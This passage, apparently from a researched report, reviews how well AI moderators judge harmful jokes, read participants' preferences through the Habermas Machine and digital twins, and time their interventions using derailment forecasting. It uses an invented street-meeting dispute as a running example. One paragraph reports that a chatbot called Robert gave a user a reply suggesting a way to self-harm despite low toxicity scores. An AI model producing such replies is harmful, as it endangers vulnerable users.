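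Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3 Pro caught 65% of the covert English text jokes, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 76%. The researchers read Gemini 3 Pro's answers and found that it often treated harmful jokes as innocent fun. Videos were difficult too. GPT-5 Pro, which received the pictures without the sound, caught 61% of the covert ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 67%.

GPT-5.2's 90% accuracy on English text is impressive, but the labels are poorly suited to debates. The annotation guideline counts a joke as harmful if it has sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar themes that could cause discomfort. This includes a pun about a student taking Viagra before an exam, although it demeans nobody in particular. Ben's bollard joke has none of these themes, so even a model that scored perfectly on this test would probably label it safe, however much it hurt Ana.

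Shafiei and Saffari's labels are closer to the problem of telling a joke from an attack. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o write jokes for particular workplaces, and kept 304. Two men with industry experience rated each joke as offensive, mildly inappropriate, neutral or wholesome, and a third man settled disagreements. In November 2024 the researchers tested five models, but never tested a model on its own jokes. The models recognised wholesome jokes well, with an average F1 of about 0.83. For offensive jokes, the average F1 was 0.32 on Claude's and 0.26 on GPT-4o's.

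One joke was that deadlines in the company's Italian office are only suggestions, like the speed limit on a Sicilian road. The annotators labeled it offensive to Italians, while Qwen2.5-72B and the very small Llama-3.2-1B labeled it neutral. The models seem to have missed the stereotype, but the example didn't specify who told the joke or to whom. A single correct label hides the difference between an Italian manager telling it to her own team in that office and a head-office executive telling it while turning down the team's budget.

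*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) used the newest models of any of these tests. It gave 354 memes to leading models as of April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Several struggled to separate harmful memes from harmless ones, and Kimi K2.6 did barely better than chance. The models were told to answer only yes or no, and they saw each meme without any surrounding conversation. Stronger models have come out since, so these results don't show the limit of what models can do, but they are a reason to test a model before using it.

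### How the target takes it

None of these benchmarks records how the target of a joke reacted. The sitcom clips come closest to real conversation, but they are scripted and labeled only for whether a line is sarcastic.

*Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to the fourth judgement, though it looked at quarrels in general, not jokes. GPT-4 wrote arguments between friends, relatives and partners, with two backstories for each, one that made a character look better and one that made the character look worse. Ninety-one people read the arguments with one backstory or the other. Those who read the unflattering one thought the character communicated worse and had more hostile intentions, although the argument was identical.

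Adding the unflattering backstory raised GPT-4o's F1 at spotting hurtful turns from 43% to 46%, but lowered Llama 4's from 53% to 37% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45% to 37%. Giving a moderator Ana and Ben's history might have made its rulings worse, at least with models of that generation. The models also consistently overestimated how good a message would make the listener feel, and a moderator with that tendency would underrate how much the bollard joke hurt. However, the human raters were also guessing, because they were strangers judging how an invented character would feel.

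*Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) is a rare study of real targets. It examines Robert, a chatbot that replies to users in China. Perspective API gave Robert's replies low average scores for toxicity and insult. The researchers then read a sample by hand, concentrating on cases where users had described discomfort, anger or distress. One reply, which could pass for dark humour, suggested a way for the user to hurt themselves. Because the chatbot wrote the replies, the study doesn't show how well a model judges jokes between people, but it does show that low toxicity scores can coexist with real distress.

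In a live discussion, an AI moderator can see how the target responds, which is evidence the benchmarks lack. If Ana had answered "only if you bring the padlock", most people would have taken the exchange as banter. Her actual answer suggests that it wasn't. But people often laugh along to avoid looking thin-skinned, and someone who goes quiet may be hurt, bored or still typing a reply. Even if Ana enjoyed the joke, another supporter of the plan who hasn't spoken yet might decide that speaking up would only bring the same treatment.

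## Working out what each participant wants

Ana's last reply suggested that Ben's joke had hurt her, but it didn't indicate what would end the quarrel. To learn that, a moderator has to work out what each person wants. This task, called preference reading, covers a person's position, how strongly they hold it, what they would accept instead, and whether they want to speak.

The transcript of the street meeting shows more about what some participants want than others. Ana wants the street closed to cars, but nobody has asked her whether delivery vans could be an exception. Ben opposes the plan and hasn't explained why. If he cares only about deliveries, he might accept a closure that starts at 10 a.m., and his rudeness would make him and Ana seem further apart than they are. Cem clearly wants to speak, because he has tried twice, but he has revealed nothing about his view. Any view a model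 assigned him would be a guess based on the kind of person he seems to be or on what most people think.

Korre and colleagues note that a moderator can treat a run of hedges, such as "maybe" or "I guess", as a cue to ask a clarifying question, and can count turns and words to see who is dominating. In the studies they reviewed, mostly from 2023 and 2024, language models labelled disagreement reliably but were less accurate at detecting how engaged people were.

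### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is the most fully developed system for working out what participants want. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on thousands of people in the UK for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Its developers at Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes something that everyone might accept. The participants never talk to each other, so the system doesn't handle insults or interruptions. It also doesn't check facts.

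A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The program repeats the process to produce several winning statements.
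5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each person privately criticises that choice. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, which the participants rank again. They then say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. The writing model has 70 billion parameters and the predictor has 1.4 billion. The researchers trained the predictor on rankings from earlier participants so it could learn which statements people with a given opinion tend to support.

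The predictions determine which statements people see, but people still choose among them in the final vote. A predictor that was wrong about Ben's preferences could therefore keep a statement he would have liked off the list.

### Combining five rankings

Suppose that two more people, Dina and Eli, join the street meeting, and a model drafts three statements:

- **Close:** close the street to cars all day.
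- **Vans:** close the street, but let delivery vans in until 10 a.m.
- **Open:** keep the street open and slow the traffic.

The model predicts these rankings:

| Participant | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close | Vans | Open |
| Dina | Close | Vans | Open |
| Ben | Open | Vans | Close |
| Eli | Open | Vans | Close |
| Cem | Vans | Close | Open |

If only first choices counted, Close and Open would tie with two votes each and Vans would come last. Pairwise comparison instead takes two statements at a time and counts how many people rank one above the other:

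- Vans beats Close by 3 to 2, with the support of Ben, Eli and Cem.
- Vans beats Open by 3 to 2, with the support of Ana, Dina and Cem.
- Close beats Open by 3 to 2, also with the support of Ana, Dina and Cem.

Vans wins because it beats both of the other options, but the model guessed Cem's ranking. The other four participants are evenly split, so the result depends entirely on that guess about the one person who hasn't been able to speak. If Cem actually prefers Close, then Close beats both of its rivals by 3 to 2, and if he prefers Open, Open does. The Habermas Machine reduces the risk of a wrong guess by getting a written opinion from everyone first, but misreading that opinion could still change the result of a narrow vote.

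Pairwise results can also form a circle. Suppose that in a group of nine, Close beats Vans by 7 to 2, Vans beats Open by 6 to 3, and Open beats Close by 5 to 4. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which also counts chains of wins and gives each chain the strength of its narrowest win. Close's chain to Open through Vans has a strength of 6, the lower of 7 and 6. Open's direct win over Close has a strength of only 5, so Close ranks ahead of Open. Close also ranks ahead of Vans, because its direct win has a strength of 7 and Vans's chain back through Open has a strength of 5. The method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which helps when one model writes all the drafts.

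Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Ana's and Ben's votes count equally even if Ana has campaigned for the closure for years and Ben would barely notice it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. They doubt that anyone can measure how strongly one person feels compared with another, and warn that people could gain influence by exaggerating. The defence is persuasive for a vote, but a mediator looking for a compromise still needs to know which points matter most to each person.

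### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time their group preferred their statement to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

That is a modest win over people who weren't professional mediators, and the task was only to write a statement. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included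 the minority's view.

The criticism round helped. Across three sets of groups with 1,692 participants in all, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In another test, people ranked revisions that used the criticisms above ones that ignored them, which suggests that they weren't just favouring whatever they had put more work into.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of people on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change among 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement.

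This control shows that reading other people's opinions wasn't enough. It doesn't show that the machine works better than talking, because the participants didn't hold a discussion either. Opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so the private process may matter more than the AI. The researchers repeated the main test with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and found a similar rise in agreement. However, opinions on some questions moved in the same direction across groups, which raises the possibility that outcomes were steered.

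To measure the minority's influence, the researchers converted each text into numbers and calculated where it fell between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, almost exactly their share. After the criticism round, the weight rose to 0.36, so minorities had more than their share of influence on the wording. Groups still moved towards the majority more often, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

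### How well models predict individuals

The best evidence on how well a current model can predict one person's opinions comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose updated version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, and took it again two weeks later. Claude then predicted their answers to 150 of its questions from different kinds of information:

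| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't answer consistently themselves, so 79.5% is a more sensible benchmark than 100%. By that standard, Claude did well with the interview and survey answers, but a moderator rarely has a two-hour interview with each person in an argument. Demographic details such as age, race and party barely helped, so a moderator has a strong reason not to infer Cem's view from them.

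Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had less encouraging results. They made a "digital twin" of each of 1,784 people by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions and prompting it to answer as that person. They then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic details, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.20.

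The studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Park and colleagues used a newer model and asked mostly about lasting attitudes, while Peng and colleagues covered varied subjects, including creativity, luxury goods and sharing news articles. Peng and colleagues also criticised an earlier version of Park and colleagues' work because readers couldn't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The updated version removes survey questions that overlap substantially with the interview. Even so, when Claude predicted how people would play economic games for real money, it did no better with interviews and survey answers than with demographics. People's remarks about fairness may therefore be a poor guide to the deal they would accept.

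A model can also predict a group well and its members badly. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about how they work and had models imitate them in judging new AI products. The models matched the overall spread of opinions but not the opinions of the particular person each was imitating. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, warns that a model's average error can be low because its predictions stay close to the population average. That might be good enough for a pollster, but a moderator deciding what to offer Ben needs to know what Ben himself wants.

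*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports the test closest to the Habermas Machine's task. Each of 4,500 people wrote an opinion and rated a summary of what others thought. Language models then guessed each rating from the opinion and the summary. The correlation between the guesses and the real ratings never exceeded 0.4. A small model trained on other people's ratings averaged about 0.48.

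Training on real judgements seems to help more than model size. Tessler and colleagues' small predictor beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that they had only prompted. In Park and colleagues' study, an open model with 27 billion parameters reached 75.2% after training on other participants' answers to the same questions, slightly better than Claude. But most street meetings have no such data to train on.

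### Asking instead of guessing

If predictions become good enough, organisers may be tempted to stop asking people what they want. The argument for this is strongest when there are too many questions for anyone to answer. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used choices that Brazilian volunteers had made among 67 policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Six models, now old, learned from some of each person's choices and predicted the others. They did better than a rule that assumed people always favour the proposals of the candidate on their side. People sometimes prefer the other side's policies, and a model can predict some of these exceptions.

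*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents can take part in discussions in place of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions without them. Opinions that agents wrote from these notes resembled each other more than opinions based on an interview about the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. This pattern suggests that the models were partly giving their own default answer, though similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

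Users could correct their agents at any time, yet only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever did. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but some may never have looked, so an operator can't treat a lack of corrections as approval.

A moderator can let participants correct its predictions of their views during the discussion. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) showed people where GPT-4.1 had placed them on a scale of support for a policy, next to a control labelled "Disagree with prediction?" The predictions, based on 45-minute interviews, were 82% accurate on average, but the interviewer had asked about the same policy areas, so some of that accuracy came from recognising views people had already stated. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest a similar display for the Habermas Machine, and a clarifying question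 whenever a prediction is uncertain.

The argument about scale hardly applies to a group of five. Asking Cem what he thinks, or asking Ben whether an exception for deliveries would change his mind, takes a few seconds and is more reliable than any prediction. Prediction is more useful for deciding what to ask, or for drafting a compromise that people can then reject.

### Minority views

A predictor that is accurate on average may still be less accurate for some people than for others, and those people then have less say in a simulated election. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the predictor should be equally accurate for everyone, and cite evidence that models may do worse with people who don't use standard English. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which tests AI-generated characters as stand-ins for people missing from a discussion, cites earlier findings that models are worse at representing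 minority perspectives and often caricature them.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also looked for this problem in summaries. For each of two questions, 18 models summarised 1,000 opinions. People who thought most Americans disagreed with them were less well represented than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs, but only about 0.02 for an open question about how AI changes people's lives. Another model scored the summaries, and its scores matched human ratings only moderately, so the exact figures are uncertain.

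The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Most came from people who didn't feel outnumbered, but the summaries tended to represent these opinions less well too. People who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly, so a summariser could easily overlook their views. If Cem finally says, "I'm not sure, but the bus stop might be a problem," his point deserves as much attention as Ben's confident "idiotic".

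The Habermas Machine's results are better than this, but they don't show that it would protect a single dissenter in a group of a thousand. It may have done better perhaps because its groups were small and the criticism round gave dissenters a second chance.

### Agreement that says very little

Everyone at the street meeting might accept "We should balance the needs of residents and businesses", but that wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Tessler and colleagues found the machine's statements informative in groups of up to five. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that seeking approval from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. They suggest finding common ground at many small virtual tables first, and then among groups of tables, so that people can check each stage.

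Low and colleagues measured the problem in ten discussions on their website, using two language models as judges. The site's usual method, in which agents write and rank the statements, scored best for representing users but only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about whether its statements represented users better than an ordinary summary did. GPT-5.4-mini rated them better only 26% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 87% of the time. Specific statements may therefore lose much less support than GPT-5.4-mini's ratings suggest.

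In the ranking example, Vans is both specific and widely acceptable because it deals with a practical need. A moderator could propose it only after learning that Ben cares about deliveries. Where no such compromise exists, the moderator could write several statements instead. The method in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) groups people with similar views and writes a short statement with one clear stance for each group.

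Some critics object to seeking agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a machine that optimises for it may work against the free exchange he valued. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the Habermas Machine's process "very controlled" because participants can't interact directly. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a response to the experiments, says that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

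Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement without agreeing with every part. In about two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, and in the rest they preferred their own words. A moderator at the street meeting could therefore record that Ana wants no vans at any hour and Ben needs them before 10 a.m., if that is what they say when asked, without pretending they agree.

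## Deciding when to step in

A moderator that understands what Ana and Ben want still has to choose when to speak. If it steps in as soon as Ben says "idiotic", it interrupts over a remark that the rule allows, and both of them may resent it. If it waits until Ana says "people like you never care", the attack has already happened. Tsirmpas and colleagues warn that interrupting a discussion that is going well irritates people, while staying silent too long can let a quarrel grow or leave someone like Cem out.

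Language models tend to speak too often in groups. *When2Speak* (2026) attributes this to training data and tests that focus on the quality of a reply and ignore its timing. *DiscussLLM* (2025) trained a model to choose at every turn between writing a message and outputting a special marker for silence. It also tried a two-part design, in which a small, fast classifier decides whether to speak and calls a language model only if so.

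Other designers use the prompt to limit when the model speaks. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a study of groups dividing up charity donations, told its facilitator to speak only when it saw a listed problem, such as one-word answers or drift off the topic, and to let small tangents run for a while. In Córdova and colleagues' system, the prompt defines scores of 60 to 70 as a moderate need to intervene and 80 to 100 as a strong one. The program acts only on scores above 70, so a moderate need never produces a message. A summary within the last five messages also lowers the score for another summary.

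A moderator can also show too much restraint. Liu and colleagues' grading instructions count silence "to let discussion emerge" as a timing error if the group hasn't started a real discussion yet.

### Three definitions of a needed intervention

Nobody can measure a moderator's timing without first deciding when it should have spoken. Tsirmpas and colleagues found three definitions in earlier research:

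- **Before derailment:** the moderator should step in at the point where the discussion would otherwise turn into personal attacks or escalate in some other way.
- **Where a professional would act:** the moderator should speak whenever a trained facilitator would have spoken.
- **Where observers agree:** the moderator should speak when people watching the discussion agree that it needs help.

By the derailment definition, the last good moment to step in at the street meeting is just after Ben's bollard joke, before Ana attacks him. The definition gives no reason to call on Cem, because nobody becomes hostile when he can't get a chance to speak. A professional moderator might have stopped the exchange after "idiotic" to let him speak. Some observers might want to address Ben's tone, while others might see nothing wrong yet.

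Researchers like the derailment definition because websites supply the labels, for example when a moderator removes a hostile comment. But this definition makes successful interventions hard to see. If a chairperson calms Ana and Ben down, the record looks like a civil discussion that never needed help.

The professional definition works only where researchers know which speakers are facilitators, and it counts everything those facilitators say as an intervention. Tsirmpas and colleagues give the example of a facilitator saying "Thank you Joe" after Joe introduces himself. This is an intervention under the professional definition but not under the derailment one, and observers might or might not count it. The observer definition also covers volunteers and ordinary users, but even experienced facilitators in the same community often disagree about what a discussion needs.

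### Forecasting derailment

Most research on timing uses the derailment definition and treats the problem as a forecast. After each comment, a model estimates the probability that the conversation will later turn into a personal attack:

p(t) = P(derailment | comments 1 to t)

The system raises an alarm the first time its forecast p(t) exceeds a threshold T. *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019) introduced the first model that updated its forecast as a conversation developed.

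Suppose the forecast for the street meeting is 0.50 after "idiotic", 0.60 after "brilliant analysis, as always" and 0.70 after the bollard joke. These numbers are invented. With a threshold of 0.65, the alarm comes after the joke, one comment before Ana's attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would trigger the alarm earlier, after Ana's sarcasm, but would also cause more false alarms.

Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, got these probabilities from language models by asking whether the conversation would derail and comparing the models' raw scores for the words "Yes" and "No":

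p(t) = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Forecasting models are hard to train because each conversation is labeled only by how it ended. Developers train the model on each conversation up to the comment before the outcome, but then use it to forecast after every comment. If a heated exchange cooled down before the end, the label shows only that it ended well. Tran and colleagues suspect this is why models overestimate the danger at tense moments. Of the 30 best thresholds they found for the top six models, 28 were above 0.5, and the average was 0.65.

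### How accurate the forecasts are

Tran and colleagues tested 13 models on 19,578 conversations from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. The researchers paired each of these with a civil conversation of similar length under the same original post, so a model couldn't succeed just by recognising a controversial topic. They trained every model on part of the data and tested it on another part, where guessing would be right half the time. The results for four of the models show the range:

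| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, the 2019 model | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | +4.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | +1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | +1.8 |

Gemma2 9B, a small open model from Google, was the most accurate. It flagged about three-quarters of the conversations that derailed, on average 3.9 comments before the attack, which would give a moderator time to act. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the conversations that stayed civil.

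Much of Gemma2's skill came from the latest comment. When the researchers showed it only that comment, without the earlier conversation, its accuracy fell by just 2.3 points, to 68.7%. A system like this partly detects tension that is already there, although its output looks like a prediction.

The last column is a new measure. Ordinary scoring stops at the first alarm, so it doesn't distinguish a model that notices people calming down from one that never changes its forecast. To calculate recovery, the researchers looked at each model's final forecast and counted the alarms it had withdrawn by then:

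recovery = share of conversations with a false alarm withdrawn − share with a correct alarm withdrawn

Gemma2 withdrew false alarms in 8.4% of all conversations and correct alarms in 6.6%, for a score of +1.8. Without the earlier comments its score was −4.7, so those comments mattered much more for withdrawing the right alarms than for accuracy. CRAFT's high score is less impressive because it raises so many false alarms that it has more of them to withdraw. A moderator can't take back a warning to Ana and Ben, but one that recovers well would at least stop pressing them once they had made up.

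None of the 13 models has more than 14 billion parameters, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier.

### Why most alarms could be false

Half of the conversations in the benchmark derail, but in most real forums the share is surely much smaller. Assume that it is 5%, so that 50 of every 1,000 threads derail. The true figure will differ from forum to forum. With Gemma2's rates:

- 76.1% of the 50 derailing threads gives about 38 correct alarms;
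- 34.2% of the 950 civil threads gives about 325 false alarms.

Only 38 of the 363 alarms are correct, or about one in ten. The real result could be better, because everyday discussions are probably easier to tell apart from hostile threads than the benchmark's civil threads, which came from the same contentious posts as the hostile ones. It could also be worse in a forum where fewer threads derail.

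The benchmark uses the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, a measure that counts a false alarm and a missed quarrel as equally bad. A moderator can weigh them differently. With eight or nine false alarms for every correct one, acting on every alarm makes sense only if the interventions work and preventing one quarrel is worth eight or nine needless interruptions.

Whether a forecast justifies stepping in depends on what the moderator would do. A public warning to Ben would be embarrassing if he was about to apologise. Inviting Cem to speak would interrupt the quarrel if the forecast is right and do almost no harm if it is wrong. Cem's two unanswered attempts are reason enough to invite him even without a forecast.

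ConvoWizard, an earlier tool, showed people in online discussions how likely their conversation was to derail. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) cites a study in which 62% of the tool's users said that false alarms were common.

### Imagining the next reply

A system can also forecast derailment by generating possible continuations of a conversation. In Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, a model wrote five continuations, a classifier judged whether each one had derailed, and the majority result became the forecast. The researchers first had to train the writing model on real arguments, because ordinary language models rarely produce offensive comments.

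On discussions between Wikipedia editors, the method raised the accuracy of a Mistral 7B classifier from 64.5% to 71.4%. GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples, scored 65.1%. It predicted derailment for 73.6% of the conversations although only half derailed, so a moderator built on it would have stepped in too often.

The best version scored 93.8% on a set of Reddit discussions, but that test was easier because each conversation ended either in a personal attack or in a comment that had changed the original poster's mind. Few discussions end so clearly. The same classifier scored 90.4% on the same discussions without imagined continuations.

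Both tests also gave the model every comment except the last, but a live moderator doesn't know when an attack is one comment away. When Zhang and colleagues showed their models only the first four comments of the Wikipedia discussions, the best accuracy was 64.9%. With only the first two, it was 56.4%, not far above guessing.

Kim and colleagues used imagined replies to decide whether to wait. They first studied how people do the task. Nine university students read a total of 84 Change My View conversations one comment at a time, and after each comment either asked for the next one or predicted an attack. By their second round, the students were about as accurate as Gemma2 on the same conversations. Their false positive rate was 15.6%, compared with 36.2% for the model, but they caught only 55.6% of the conversations that derailed.

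On average, the students raised the alarm when the model estimated the risk at 0.61, and the model raised it at 0.72, so the students weren't simply waiting for worse behaviour. They seemed to be better at recognising arguments that were about to calm down, as the estimated risk fell right after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's. These figures are rough because there were only nine players, with ten conversations each per round.

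Kim and colleagues then made the software wait in a similar way. When the forecast crosses the threshold, a second model writes ten possible next replies, and the forecaster scores the conversation with each one added. If at least eight of these versions look calm, the system waits for the real reply.

In one thread about Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life, a participant asked another, "So what is your opinion?", then made a pointed guess at the answer. The forecast crossed the threshold, but nine of the ten imagined replies were calm, so the system waited. The question turned out to be sincere and the thread stayed civil. The system also waited in an argument about God, where nine of the ten imagined replies were again calm. The real reply was milder than what came before but ended with a sarcastic "There, that better?", which was unlike anything in the imagined replies. Moderators later removed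 a comment from that thread for hostility.

Across the test data, waiting cut the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and recall from 76.1% to 68.4%. Accuracy stayed at 70.9% because half of the test conversations derail, so the extra misses cancel out the avoided false alarms. At the assumed derailment rate of 5%, the trade-off is better, with about four fewer quarrels caught and about 72 fewer false alarms per 1,000 threads. Even so, only about one alarm in eight would be correct, compared with about one in six for the students.

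A higher threshold would have achieved most of this without imagined replies. With the best threshold for the test data, which no operator could know in advance, the original system matched the false positive rate of the version with imagined replies, and its recall was 66.8% rather than 68.4%. The imagined replies therefore add a small gain, which depends on how well a model can guess what people like Ana and Ben will say next.

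### Moving to another community

Programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing software, argue differently from people on a debate forum. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) collected 159 GitHub threads that turned toxic after earlier comments had marked a turn for the worse, and 207 that didn't turn toxic. Bitter frustration appeared in 43% of those earlier comments, impatience in 23% and insults in only 6%.

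The typical gap between the first such sign and the first toxic comment was three comments. In 64% of the threads the toxic comment came within 24 hours, but in a quarter it took more than a week. A moderator on a site like this may have to remember that a thread is tense long after people have stopped commenting.

The researchers had a language model forecast in two steps. It first summarised how people were treating one another, leaving out the technical content, and then estimated the probability of toxicity from the summary alone. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, worked best with a threshold of 0.3:

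| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 100% | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 86% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 48% | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 98% | 33% | 0.49 |

These results are much better than those on Reddit, but the test was easier. The model read each toxic thread up to the comment just before the first toxic one, so it didn't have to work out when to act. The researchers also left out 34 of the 198 toxic threads because the toxicity came without warning, though a live moderator would face those threads too. On 308 GitHub threads from another research team, about a fifth of them toxic, the best F1 was 0.80.

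Imran and colleagues suggest alerting human moderators when the probability is above 0.7 and sending participants automatic reminders about civility when it is between 0.3 and 0.7. Oddly, the participants would then receive the less certain alarms. An operator worried about irritating people might do the opposite and have a human check the doubtful cases.

A model trained in one community may be of little use in another. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, trained models to forecast derailment on Wikipedia, Reddit or GitHub and tested them on the other two. They averaged macro-F1 scores over training sets of different sizes; guessing scores 50. A standard model scored 65 on Reddit after training on Reddit, but 49 after training on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, however, the model trained on Reddit scored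 61, almost as high as the 62 scored by the one trained on Wikipedia.

Training the model to recognise what people do with their words, such as criticising, agreeing or complaining, helped in most of these transfers. It raised the score from 59 to 65 for a model that moved from Wikipedia to GitHub. But every model that moved from GitHub to Reddit scored below 37, partly because a threshold chosen for one site didn't suit the other. A residents' association that installed a ready-made forecaster would need to check the threshold against its own past discussions.

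Yuan and colleagues also object to raising an alarm after a single high forecast, because one odd prediction early on would permanently flag a civil conversation. They instead scored models on the average forecast across all turns. An average is steadier, but in a live debate it would react more slowly to a sudden insult. Their forecasts became more accurate as the attack came closer, so a moderator that waits for a confident forecast will have less time to act.

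### When experts and models would step in

Forecasting deals only with hostility. In July 2026, Tsirmpas and colleagues published a comparison based on the observer definition, which also covers encouragement, questions and drift off the topic. They took 1,224 excerpts of six comments each from online forums, formal debates, broadcasts and community conversations, and kept 721 after the participants flagged some as malformed. They recruited 11 experts in computational social science, ten of whom finished. The experts rated whether each excerpt called for encouraging good behaviour, discouraging bad behaviour, or not intervening. Six open language models then did the same task.

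Most of the experts chose not to intervene in a large majority of cases, and they were most certain when they thought no intervention was needed. The models chose to intervene much more often, especially to encourage people. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the majority of the models. The researchers looked closely at the five most extreme of these and found people telling stories or sharing their views without quarrelling. In one, they were discussing gender, education and changes in the job market. Perhaps the models intervened to praise conversations that the experts thought were going well without help.

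The experts also disagreed with one another, sometimes because they were looking at different comments. In an excerpt about political correctness and the First World War, half wanted encouragement and half wanted discouragement. The opening comments were polite and hedged, but the later ones were turning hostile, so a moderator could justify either thanking the first speakers or warning the later ones.

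The same study included a separate task, based on the professional definition, in which a model read a comment and up to three before it, then predicted whether the real facilitator spoke next. Some language models predicted an intervention almost every time, and others almost never did. Most predicted too many interventions in Wikipedia disputes and too few in spoken discussions, so a model's behavior in one setting is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

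ModernBERT, a much smaller classifier trained on the facilitators' past decisions, predicted interventions more reliably, with the highest F1 in all five collections (0.39 to 0.52). The comparison slightly favored it, because the language models received instructions but no training on those decisions. The classifier wasn't good either, since in every collection more than half of the interventions it predicted were at points where the facilitator had stayed silent.

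The study tested six older open language models in compressed form: two sizes each of OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, plus Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models may step in less often.

Both tasks judged the models against human practice, which is an imperfect standard. The experts studied language and online behaviour, but the study didn't require them to have run discussions themselves. No one tested whether the experts' choices would have led to better discussions than the models' choices. Chairpersons also miss things, so a model would be marked down for noticing Cem when a busy human didn't. To find out whose timing was better, researchers would need to have moderators step in at different moments and measure what the group does next.

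## Choosing what to say, and tests with simulated participants

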